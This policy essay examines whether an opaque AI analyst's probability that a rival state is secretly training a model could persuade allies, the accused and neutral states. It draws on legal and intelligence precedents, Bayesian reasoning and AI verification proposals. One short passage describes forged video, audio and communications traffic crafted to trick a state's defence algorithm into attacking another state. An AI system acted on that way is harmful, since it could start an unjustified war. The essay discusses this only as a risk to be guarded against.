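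The tribunal had less protection against selective disclosure. Tolimir asked Ruez about images of the fighting between Serb forces and a Bosnian army division. These might have helped the defence argue that some of the dead had been killed in combat. According to the news agency SENSE, Ruez replied that his team had never asked the Americans for them. Wells adds that NATO governments withheld evidence against the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević for as long as they thought he might help reach a peace settlement. State A could likewise supply genuine images of state B's site and withhold any that suggest an innocent explanation.

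### Why the DNA evidence went through a different test

The tribunal treated DNA analysis differently. The International Commission on Missing Persons identified victims by comparing DNA from their remains with DNA from relatives' blood. It reported a match only when it calculated a probability of at least 99.95%. The judges were not geneticists, but the method was open enough for other experts to challenge it.

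In the Popović trial, the defence called its own experts to challenge the DNA results. A defence lawyer asked the forensic anthropologist Debra Komar to explain to the ICTY what the commission counted as a match. Another expert, Dušan Dunjić, faced questions at the ICTY about his complaint that he had been given too few hours to finish his analysis. The judges concluded that the challenge "serves only to strengthen" the case for the DNA results. They could say this because the experts had looked for a serious flaw and, in the judges' view, had not found one.

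Logan (2026), in *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, draws on both kinds of evidence. Logan, an international relations scholar, starts from the problem that governments usually account for a decision to go to war through minutes, memos and other records, and an AI system leaves no comparable record of its reasoning. She argues that the tribunal managed without full transparency by using three other safeguards:

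- **Corroboration** means that evidence from different sources supports the same finding, as the exhumations supported the images.
- **Contestability** means that opponents can challenge the evidence and the people who produced it, as the defence experts did with the DNA.
- **Authenticity** means that the court has grounds to believe an item is genuine, because it trusts the source or can trace who has handled it.

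Logan is mainly concerned with holding decision-makers accountable, which is easier than persuading a neutral state to support sanctions. Her argument also depends on which of the tribunal's two approaches should apply to an AI conclusion. She explains that the judges treated the satellite images much like official documents and could presume the images genuine because they came from the American government. The judges treated the DNA results as forensic evidence because experts had processed the raw material to produce them.

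State A's 92% is far more processed than a photograph, so it should be treated like the DNA evidence. An expert could recalculate a DNA match from the genetic profiles and point to a mistake, but no expert could do that with the 92%, although it needs such a check more. State A also could not expect state C to presume its output genuine, as the judges did with the American images.

### Corfu Channel and the missing naval orders

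In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice but could not prove who had laid the mines. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's help, relying partly on a former Yugoslav naval officer who repeated what others had told him. In April 1949 the Court refused to accept this hearsay, because such a grave charge against a state required more certainty.

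The Court still held Albania responsible, on the narrower ground that it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The judges recognised that a state often cannot get direct proof of what happens in territory another state controls. They therefore let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided it left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania's control of its waters was not enough to prove its guilt or shift the burden of proof.

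The Court decided the matter on the grounds that Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and that lookouts on the coast could have seen anyone laying mines there. To check the second point, it sent naval experts from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to run a test there at night. They concluded that properly placed lookouts would have noticed the minelaying in normal weather.

Britain also withheld evidence. Albania claimed that the warships had entered the channel to intimidate it, so the Court asked to see their orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The Court did not hold the refusal against Britain. It judged the voyage by what the ships had done and found that they had a right to pass.

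State A would benefit from the Court's approach to indirect evidence, because state B controls the site and the chips. But the Court gave special weight to facts that were "linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion", and it set out each link in its judgment so that Albania could dispute it. State A could make a similar argument from power lines and chip shipments, but it could not add the AI analyst's 92% as another link, because nobody can say which facts produced that figure or how.

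Three weeks after the explosions, Britain searched for evidence by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent, and it recovered 22 mines. The Court used what Britain had found but ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. State A could not assume that its need for proof would entitle it to enter state B.

### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea was closer to the case of state B. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, in a single operation. IAEA inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same separation, and the samples pointed to several rounds of separation over different years.

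American satellite images showed two undeclared sites nearby that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea seemed to have disguised one of them. Samples might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had really made, but it said the sites were military facilities and refused access.

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, had the satellite images shown to the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, in a closed session in February 1993. The United States did not let the Board examine how its satellites worked. North Korea objected to the agency's use of intelligence from a hostile state. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to admit inspectors to both sites and gave it a month to respond.

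On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had breached its inspection agreement and reported the breach to the UN Security Council. In May the Council urged North Korea to reconsider and comply, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium programme but postponed the dispute over the two sites. The inspection the Board had demanded never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

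The Board had good reason to demand an inspection. Even a member that distrusted every American image still had to explain the agency's own samples, and the images gave the inspectors specific places to look. It is unclear how many members would have supported the demand without the images, but winning support on the images alone would probably have been much harder.

State A has images but nothing like the samples. North Korea was accused of a specific mismatch between plutonium and waste, which it could try to explain, but a figure of 92% would give State B no such mismatch to address. North Korea's reaction also shows that even a demand for an inspection, one of the milder forms of enforcement, can set off a crisis.

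### Kadi and the lawyers who saw the secrets

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets two days later. Neither the committee nor the EU gave him the evidence against him, so he challenged the EU measure in its courts.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Kadi's favour in 2008. It held that the EU had to respect his rights even when carrying out a Security Council decision, and that he could not defend himself without knowing why he was on the list. The EU then sent him a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept his assets frozen. One allegation was that a foundation he had helped to run had links to al-Qaeda. Kadi replied to each allegation.

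In a second judgment, in July 2013, the Court found most of the allegations specific enough for him to answer. But the EU had produced no evidence to support them, so the sanctions were not justified. By then the UN had removed him from its list.

In the 2013 judgment, the court held that one well-supported reason could be enough to justify the sanctions, and it did not require authorities to publish all their secrets. If security prevented an authority from showing evidence to the accused, the judges could look at it themselves and consider whether a summary would be enough. If the authority withheld the evidence from the judges too, they had to decide the case without it. The burden of proof was on the authority, not Kadi.

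Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can read secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the accused. After reading it, an advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the accused without permission. The advocate may therefore read an informant's claim that he met the accused in Kabul in June, but be unable to ask the accused where he was that month.

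In a 2009 case against Britain, the European Court of Human Rights said that special advocates were useful only if the accused knew enough to instruct them. If the government alleged that he had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he might be able to provide an alibi. He could say much less in response to a general claim that he belonged to an extremist group. Similarly, if state B were accused of training a model at a named site since March, it could offer records for that period, but it could not do so if told only that there was a 92% chance of an unspecified violation.

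These rulings protect individuals, but governments do not automatically have the same rights before sanctions are imposed on them. State A and state B could write similar protections into their agreement. A lawyer both states accept would be harder to find than one cleared by a single government, because state A would be showing its intercepts to someone who represents state B.

### When nobody can explain the method

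In each of these disputes, somebody could have explained the withheld information to the court or agency if permitted. American engineers understood the satellites, British officers had read the naval orders, and the officials who accused Kadi presumably knew where their information came from. If state A disclosed everything about its AI analyst, experts would have the files and the weights, but still nobody to ask why the answer was 92%.

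Corroboration is the safeguard that depends least on an explanation, provided the supporting evidence is separate from what the AI analyst used. Wells describes a recent Ukrainian case in which a court convicted the Russian commander Klim Kerzhaev in his absence over a 2022 attack on a couple's car. A military drone had filmed the attack, police found shell casings at the scene, and a soldier described the same events in intercepted phone calls. The video and the phone calls supported each other because neither came from the other. State A, by contrast, could not cite its satellite images as corroboration for the 92% if the system had already used them to reach that figure.

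State A can authenticate the AI analyst's inputs and record which version of the system produced the result. It could prove that a customs record was genuine and unaltered, but that would not show that the system had drawn the right conclusion from it.

State B could contest the conclusion only in part. Its cleared advocate could discover that all six intercepted messages came from one engineer, challenge the engineer's reliability and ask state A to run the analysis without the messages. She could also have a different AI system examine the same file. Logan suggests that competing systems could help by producing alternative accounts. But if the figure stayed at 92% without the messages, the advocate could not question the reasoning behind it.

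Some legal scholars would allow testing to fill that gap. Wells cites an argument by Paul Grimm, a former American federal judge, and his co-authors that a judge need not understand every detail of an AI system if independent testing shows it is valid and reliable. Grimm took a stricter view of disclosure in an earlier co-written article, arguing that the party relying on the system must reveal enough about its training data, development and operation for the other side to evaluate it. Both approaches would suit an AI that reads number plates, since testers can check its answers against thousands of real plates. They would help state A much less, because it has no known hidden training runs to test its analyst on.

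State A could avoid much of the difficulty by using the conclusion only as a lead. When an image led Ruez to a possible grave, he could visit the site without first proving that the image was reliable, and the prosecution could later rely on what investigators found there. The AI analyst could similarly direct human investigators to state B's site. If they found purchase orders for an undeclared run, state A could present those and leave out the 92%. If they found nothing, state A would have no more evidence than before, and the precedents would give it little support for treating the AI's conclusion as proof.

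## What would persuade allies, the accused state and neutral states?

No court is likely to rule on state A's accusation before A wants to act on it. A will have to persuade other governments, which will judge A as well as the evidence, so the same 92% figure may convince an ally but do little to persuade a neutral state.

### Why the same accusation moves listeners differently

Suppose a foreign minister thinks there is a 10% chance that state B is cheating, and is certain that state A would accuse B if B were cheating. How much an accusation should change her mind then depends on how likely A would be to accuse B if B were innocent.

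Suppose she puts that chance at 5%. In 1,000 situations like this one, B would be cheating in 100, and A would accuse it in all of them. B would be innocent in the other 900, and A would accuse it in 45 of them. Since 100 of the 145 accusations would be true, she should now believe there is a 69% chance that B is cheating.

A second minister also starts at 10%, but he thinks A would accuse an innocent B half the time. He expects 450 false accusations alongside the 100 true ones, so his belief rises only to about 18%. The two ministers now disagree about B because they disagree about how often A would accuse it falsely.

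A more accurate AI analyst does little to persuade someone who doubts A's honesty, because A could make a false accusation on purpose as well as by mistake. Suppose a third minister accepts that the analyst wrongly flags an innocent B only 5% of the time, but suspects a 20% chance that A would accuse an innocent B whatever the system found. The total chance of a false accusation is then 24%, and her belief that B is guilty rises to 32%. If A's engineers eliminated every false alarm, it would rise only to 36%.

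### Allies and the second opinion

Allies usually start with more trust, as the 1962 briefings showed, and state A can share more evidence with them. An ally's intelligence service could read the six intercepted messages, compare them with its own sources and ask whether the engineer who sent them could have known about the run. It could also give the whole file to its own AI analyst.

Suppose two AI systems each wrongly flag an innocent site 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same innocent site in only 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). But if half of each system's errors have a shared cause, such as the same vendor, training data or feed of intercepts, that cause alone makes both systems wrong in 2.5% of cases. Coincidence raises the total to about 2.6%, roughly ten times the rate for independent errors.

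The minister who trusts A's motives went from 10% to 69% belief after one system's accusation. A second system that agreed would raise her belief to 98% if its errors were independent of the first's, but only to 81% if the two systems shared half their errors.

Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But the agreement was stronger among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. State A and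 its ally would both want the most accurate models available, so their systems might be especially likely to make the same mistakes.

A buyer may not know that two products are related. Kim and colleagues compared a Google model with one from the company Writer and found that when both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

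Forecasts show a similar pattern. In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each estimated probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. The models are now old, and the measure exaggerates the problem. It counts the gap between forecast and outcome as the error, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would appear perfectly correlated without sharing a specific mistake. Even so, an ally should not treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

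Allies may also share assumptions about state B. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) warn in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* that a state may build faulty preconceptions about other states into its algorithms. A close ally that has read the same reports about B for years may build in the same preconceptions. If the engineer is lying, both states' systems will process his lies, however differently their developers built them.

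The most useful ally is therefore one with its own sources. It could analyse its own material before seeing A's file or the 92%, then compare results. Its own satellite images or informant might also persuade its ministers more than another percentage would.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021 the United States concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and tried to convince its allies. Frank Leith Jones's *Out of the Shadows* (2026), a study for the US Army War College, gives a detailed account. It relies heavily on what American officials later told journalists, so it may flatter those officials.

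President Biden's advisers briefed him in mid-October, using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. At a summit in Rome at the end of the month, he shared some of the details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible.

In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. French and German officials objected that Russia had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a way to frighten the Ukrainian government. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her assessment. A British official stood up and said, "She's right," according to a Washington Post account excerpted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022).

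According to the same account, French and German officials remembered America's emphatic claims about Iraq. Some officials also recalled that, only months earlier, the United States had badly overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive. Like the second minister, they had reason to think that the United States might be wrong even when it sounded certain. The allies asked for more proof and received some, but the Americans withheld much of the raw intelligence to protect their sources, and France and Germany remained unconvinced.

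After a month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about the analysis but agreed to start planning in case it was right. France and Germany could accept this because planning was a small commitment and nobody had to punish Russia on the intelligence alone. The harshest measures, such as heavy sanctions, would follow only if Russia attacked.

Ukraine's leaders had their own reasons to doubt the warnings. When the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, visited Washington in November, an American official told him to start digging trenches. "We asked for details; there were none," he recalled, in an extract reproduced on Seenthis. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) describes President Zelensky's complaints that the public warnings were causing panic and driving away foreign investors. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, however, said publicly in November that he expected an attack in January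 or February. He had access to American assessments as well as his own information.

In December the White House gave the Washington Post a declassified document and satellite photographs. They indicated that Russia might attack with up to 175,000 troops, and that about half of the battle groups were already in position. Commercial satellite images let outsiders check that the troops were there, but not whether Putin intended to use them, which was what the sceptics doubted.

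On 17 February 2022 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council how he expected Russia to attack Ukraine. He acknowledged that some people doubted American information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong. According to the Mossel Bay Advertiser's *US challenges Russia to make unequivocal statement against invading Ukraine* (2022), he said that events "unfolding in plain sight" for months supported his claims. Russia's deputy foreign minister called the claims "baseless", but Russia invaded a week later.

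The doubters were right that Russia had too few troops to take and hold most of Ukraine. French and German officials had assumed that Putin would see this too. American officials correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Russia's attack on the city failed. France dismissed its head of military intelligence that spring, after his agency had judged a large invasion unlikely, according to European press reports cited by The Washington Times (2022).

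The warnings prepared the allies, though they did not convince all of them. NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, concludes that the releases, often supplemented by open sources, helped the allies begin to organise a joint response. Oana Lungescu, then NATO's spokesperson, later said the alliance could raise the alarm because it combined American intelligence with information from other partners, according to RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025).

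Anyone could watch Russia's tanks arrive, and the invasion settled the argument within months. State A would have a harder task, because outsiders could not see state B's chips training a model, and no public event may ever show whether the training happened.

### Bare claims, costly claims and checkable claims

One of the American warnings came with no evidence that the public could examine. On 3 February 2022 the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked for the evidence. Price replied that he had just given it, and offered him a transcript of the briefing. "That's not evidence, Ned. That's you saying it," Lee answered, according to Mediaite's *Reporter GRILLS State Department Spox on Russia Claims*. Lee also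 said he remembered the claims about Iraq's weapons.

Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Price said the department had to protect its sources. Britain backed the accusation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The U.S. Warning of a Fake Russian Video Isn't "Alex Jones Territory"* argued that it was plausible because Russia had used fabricated evidence before. That history is a reason to start with an estimate higher than 10%, but Price's statement added little to it, because a government that was lying could have said the same thing.

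A claim is more persuasive when the accuser would lose something if it were false. Suppose state A names the building, invites inspectors chosen by state C and deposits a large sum that state B will receive if they find no undeclared run. The second minister thought A would accuse an innocent B half the time. If he thinks the deposit lowers that to 5%, his belief that B is guilty rises to 69% instead of 18%, although A has shown him no new evidence about B.

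Accepting the risk of a loss is a sign of A's honesty only if the loss depends on the accusation being false. A ban on chip sales to B would cost A's chipmakers money whether or not B was guilty, and it might please A's AI companies by leaving a competitor short of chips. State C should therefore not take the ban as a sign that A is honest.

Even a well-designed deposit protects only against lying, because a government that sincerely trusted a faulty AI analyst would still pay it. To protect against honest mistakes, C needs a claim that an inspector could find false, such as "this building contains 40,000 chips that have been training one model since March". A 92% probability is not enough, because an inspector could not find it false.

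In 2022 the US government accepted some of this risk when it told Americans to leave Ukraine and described the coming Russian attack in detail. It knew that critics would bring up Iraq again if no attack came. State A could gain credibility in the same way only if its AI analyst made specific predictions that would soon prove right or wrong.

### What the accused state needs to hear

State B's leaders already know whether it is cheating, unless a company or ministry is running the project without telling them. In that case, a private warning might be enough to make the leaders investigate.

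If state B's leaders are guilty, they already know the charge is true, so state A only needs to convince them that others will believe it and act. In early November 2021, Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell Putin that the United States could see his preparations and to describe the consequences of an invasion. Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to attack. According to Jones, Putin expected domestic politics to distract France and Germany, and high energy costs and dependence on Russian gas to make Europe less willing to impose sanctions.

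Blinken later credited the public disclosures with delaying the invasion. That may be true but is hard to test, and the disclosures did not prevent the invasion. A guilty B would make a similar calculation about chip sellers and voters in state C. An unexplained 92% would help B, because B could publicly ask how A knows and A would have no good answer. A more detailed accusation would be harder to dismiss but might show B what to hide.

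If B is innocent, it needs a way to clear itself without exposing unrelated secrets. Its data centre may hold a company's unreleased model or the military's plans, and an inspector from A might be a spy. B also needs to know beforehand that a clean result will count as evidence of its innocence. If A would treat an empty site as proof that B had moved the run, B would expose its secrets without clearing itself.

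An inspection that protected those secrets would also help everyone else interpret a refusal. Suppose 90% of guilty states would refuse a highly intrusive inspection, but 60% of innocent ones would too. If B refused, the second minister's belief that B is guilty would rise only from 18% to 25%. Now suppose inspectors could check the chips without seeing anything else, so only 10% of innocent states would refuse, while 90% of guilty states still would. A refusal would then raise his belief from 18% to 67%.

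### Neutral states and the accuser's interests

State C has more reason than an ally to suspect a pretext. Suppose state A has the world's leading AI project and B has the second-best. If A persuades other countries to shut B's site, it removes its closest competitor, whether or not B broke the agreement. C's chipmakers could lose a customer, and its government could become more dependent on A's AI. Deeks and colleagues expect that some states may intentionally misuse algorithms to carry out aggression.

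An opaque system makes this misuse easier. In 2003, officials who wanted a stronger case had to get it past analysts who could object in writing. An official with an AI analyst might not need anyone to lie. If its answers to the same question varied between 40% and 95%, she could run the analysis fifty times, report one of the highest results and delete the rest. Every document in the file could be genuine, and the system would have produced the reported figure. C also cannot easily tell whether the accuser has no explanation for the system's conclusion or is hiding a bad one.

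State A could reduce the suspicion by fixing its rules before it sees the results. It could announce how many times it will run the analysis and which version of the system it will use, and deposit a record of every run with a third party. C would want an explanation if the system had only ever flagged A's rivals, so A could also apply it to its own data centres and those of its allies, and accept the same inspections when one is flagged.

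A's most convincing step would be to offer to suspend its own training runs of the same size for as long as B's site stayed shut. This would give up the advantage A gains from the shutdown, so A would have much less reason to invent a dangerous run in B, though it would still have a reason to stop a real one. A may well refuse if it believes other rivals are close behind. C could reasonably take a refusal into account, but the refusal would not prove the accusation false.

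C also has a reason to find the evidence unconvincing if its companies sell chips to B, and demanding more proof can be a polite way to avoid a decision that would hurt its own interests. On 2 March 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was not in doubt, 141 countries in the UN General Assembly voted to condemn it. Another 35 abstained, including India and China, and many of the countries that voted in favour never imposed sanctions. Even if state A persuades C that B is cheating, it will still have to persuade C that enforcement is worth the harm to C's interests.

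### What forgery does to the exhibit

Even if state A had a photograph as clear as those of 1962, state C might ask whether software had made it. In 2018, Deeks and colleagues described machine-made video and audio forgeries, including fake orders to attack. They imagined an aggressor combining such forgeries with invented communications traffic to make one state's defence algorithm attack another state. State A could therefore present a fake in good faith if its AI analyst had mistaken it for real evidence.

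The possibility of forgery also helps a guilty state, which can dismiss real evidence as fake. Zorin could call Stevenson's photographs false in 1962, but few people then knew how anyone would fake a series of aerial images. If State B said the same about a genuine picture today, many people would find it believable.

Cryptography can restore some of an image's lost value as evidence. A camera can contain a secret digital key. When it takes a picture, it makes a fingerprint of the file, as in a sealed prediction, and signs the fingerprint with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this camera signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If A showed C a signed image of B's site, C could confirm that nobody had added a power line to the image after the camera signed it.

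The signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the key, so if A built the satellite, A could sign a forgery. C would have more reason to trust an image from a commercial operator in a country with no stake in the dispute, and more still if C chose the time and ordered the picture itself. A could also publish the fingerprints of its images on the day it took them. To fake six months of construction, it would then have had to start forging images six months before it made the accusation.

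Proof of an image's origin does not show whether someone staged the scene. In 1961 Stevenson showed the UN a photograph of a real bomber in false Cuban markings, and a modern camera would have given that photograph a valid digital signature. The film that Price described in 2022, with its actors and corpses, would also have received one.

Intercepted calls are harder to authenticate than pictures, because C cannot order another recording of the same conversation. Software can now imitate a voice from a short sample. A's signature on the file would show only that A possessed it, and A might refuse to reveal which line it had tapped. C could instead check a detail from the call against another source. If the engineer mentioned a cooling failure on a certain night, a commercial satellite with a heat sensor may have recorded it. A match would make the call more believable if A could not have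 seen the satellite's data before producing the recording.

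## Can the conclusion be turned into evidence that others can check?

State A can best address the opacity problem by treating the 92% only as a lead, as the Srebrenica investigators sometimes treated satellite images, and basing its accusation on what people find at the site. State C would then judge a purchase record or an inspector's report instead of a system it cannot check.

### Why checking is easier than finding

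Some problems are hard to solve, but their answers are easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could take several minutes with a pencil. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds, and the check is equally good whether the person who suggested those numbers worked them out or guessed.

The AI analyst's alarms could similarly guide investigators looking for hidden training runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, about 96% of the alarms were false, far too many for an alarm to serve as proof. But checking the 105 or so flagged sites would uncover most of the hidden runs.

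A lead can come even from someone with an obvious motive to lie, and that motive hardly matters once inspectors have found a violation. In 2002 an opposition group that wanted to bring down Iran's government revealed secret nuclear work there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how IAEA inspections then found that Iran had violated its obligations.

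How A found a lead still matters when the evidence it led to is ambiguous. Suppose 1% of innocent data centres have an odd pattern of purchases by coincidence. If state A checked 100 sites and reported the one with the odd pattern, that is about what it should expect to find if every site were innocent. C should therefore ask how many leads A followed and what became of the others. C would have less reason to worry about this if A had found a log of an undeclared run, which an innocent site would almost never contain.

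### The reactor at al-Kibar

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of an April press briefing, describes how American intelligence agencies went from a vague lead to strong evidence in Syria. By 2003 the agencies thought that contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists probably concerned a nuclear project, but they did not know where it was. In 2005 new information pointed to the Deir al-Zor region in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates, at a place they called al-Kibar.

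The satellite images did not show what the building was for. Thin outer walls and a false roof hid its shape, and it had no visible cooling system. In spring 2007, the Americans obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building. The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and an arrangement of vertical tubes like the one in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts linked the photographs to al-Kibar by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images.

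Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria demolished the rest in October, buried the remains and put up a new building on top. The demolition briefly exposed heavy concrete structures that matched those in the photographs. American officials said nothing publicly for more than seven months, because they feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate.

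At the briefing they refused to say how they had acquired the photographs, but did say how strong the evidence was for each claim. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor. At the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that its plutonium was for weapons. They believed the claim about weapons because they could think of no other use for the reactor. But a weapons programme also needs a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, and they knew of none near the site. Powell had never distinguished his evidence from his inferences this clearly for the Security Council.

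Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the building "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on the Israeli bombs. Syria then largely stopped cooperating. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* records that the agency still had enough information to conclude in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. That June, the agency's Board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

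Much stronger confirmation came after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples the agency had taken at related locations in 2024 also contained processed uranium. The new government then let inspectors in. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Inspectors also verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods, and linked another location to planned reprocessing, the step missing from the 2008 evidence. The Board unanimously closed the case on 9 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026).

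Even then, the agency's report kept the words "very likely", according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was well suited to making weapons material but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". The physical evidence had nearly settled what the building was but left Assad's plans for it unresolved.

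Al-Kibar is good evidence for the method, because the Americans kept their source secret and others could still check much of the claim. It also shows that a strike before inspection can put evidence out of reach, since the bombing and the clean-up left much of it underground for almost 19 years. If inspectors had entered the building in the summer of 2007, they could probably have recognised a reactor within hours, though Syria might well have refused to admit them.

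### What could serve as an exhibit for AI

Photographs cannot show what state B's chips are computing, so researchers who study how to verify AI agreements expect to rely on records of chips and money, and on people who know about the project.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips through the supply chain rather than relying on spotting secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and look for any that were missing. Each site could also log its computing jobs, so inspectors could work out whether enough unexplained computing time remained for an illegal run.

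For example, 40,000 chips running continuously provide 28.8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can verify that lawful jobs used 27 million of them. If an illegal run needs at least 20 million chip-hours, it would take about 11 months to complete with the unverified 1.8 million a month. Site B could therefore clear itself of a three-month run, provided inspectors can tell whether the log is true. Scher and Thiergart consider that difficult and suggest, among other things, repeating some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.

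*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests other evidence, of the kind police gather. Investigators could look for payments for rented chips and signs of unusual hiring, search offices and computers, and interview researchers and people close to them. They could also run sting operations, in which an agent posing as the organiser of a secret project tries to rent chips. If a bank record showed that one of B's ministries had rented 40,000 chips through a shell company, an auditor from state C could examine the record and B could try to explain it, though it would not prove that the ministry had trained anything.

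An insider could say what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, suggests that people working on a secret project may come forward because they fear what they are building. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when the treaty banning such weapons had no inspections. Insiders can also lie, as Curveball did, so a whistleblower's story should count as another lead until she produces a document or names a machine that inspectors can examine.

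### Three outcomes of a challenge inspection

Suppose the AI analyst names a site in state B. State A buys commercial satellite images, which show a new data centre, and obtains purchase records showing that 40,000 chips went there through two intermediaries. State A shows this material to the sceptical minister in state C and leaves out the 92%.

The minister starts, as before, with a 10% belief that B is cheating. He would expect to see evidence like this for 90% of guilty sites and 10% of innocent ones, so his belief rises to 50%. The rate for innocent sites has to describe those that A might bring to him, not average data centres, because the AI analyst picks out sites that look suspicious.

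State A then requests a challenge inspection. As in the earlier example, 90% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones would refuse an intrusive inspection. Suppose also that inspectors find the run at seven of every ten guilty sites they enter, and never mistake lawful work for a violation. In 200 cases like this one, half of them guilty, the results would be:

| Outcome | Guilty cases | Innocent cases | Minister's belief that B is guilty |
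|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find the run | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Inspectors find nothing | 3 | 40 | 7% |
| B refuses | 90 | 60 | 60% |

If inspectors find the run, A can present their report without mentioning the AI analyst. The minister should then be nearly certain of B's guilt, but not completely, because inspectors make mistakes. If the inspectors find nothing, he should think B is probably innocent. Most of that change comes from B's willingness to open the site, which would lower his belief in B's guilt from 50% to 20% before the inspection began.

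Refusals happen in 150 of the 200 cases and barely change his mind, so State A could follow the method perfectly and still usually end up with little more than it had before it asked.

### What a refusal shows

A refusal is weak evidence when an innocent state B would also have reasons to refuse, such as other secrets to protect or fear of attack. Iran has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear facilities since American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, and the IAEA cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran has argued it need not accept full monitoring while American attacks threaten it. Iran also complained that an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. A government might make these arguments because it feared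 another air strike or because it was hiding uranium. The IAEA said it could not rule out that the material had been diverted, which is different from finding that it had been.

A state that refuses access may still break an agreement, whatever it is hiding. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to meet its reporting obligations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. State C could likewise treat B's refusal as a breach without accepting that B had trained a model.

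Better rules would make a refusal more informative. Wasil and colleagues write that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state has no right to refuse it. If an AI agreement combined that rule with inspections that protected other secrets, so that only 10% of innocent states refused, a refusal would raise the minister's belief to 90% instead of 60%.

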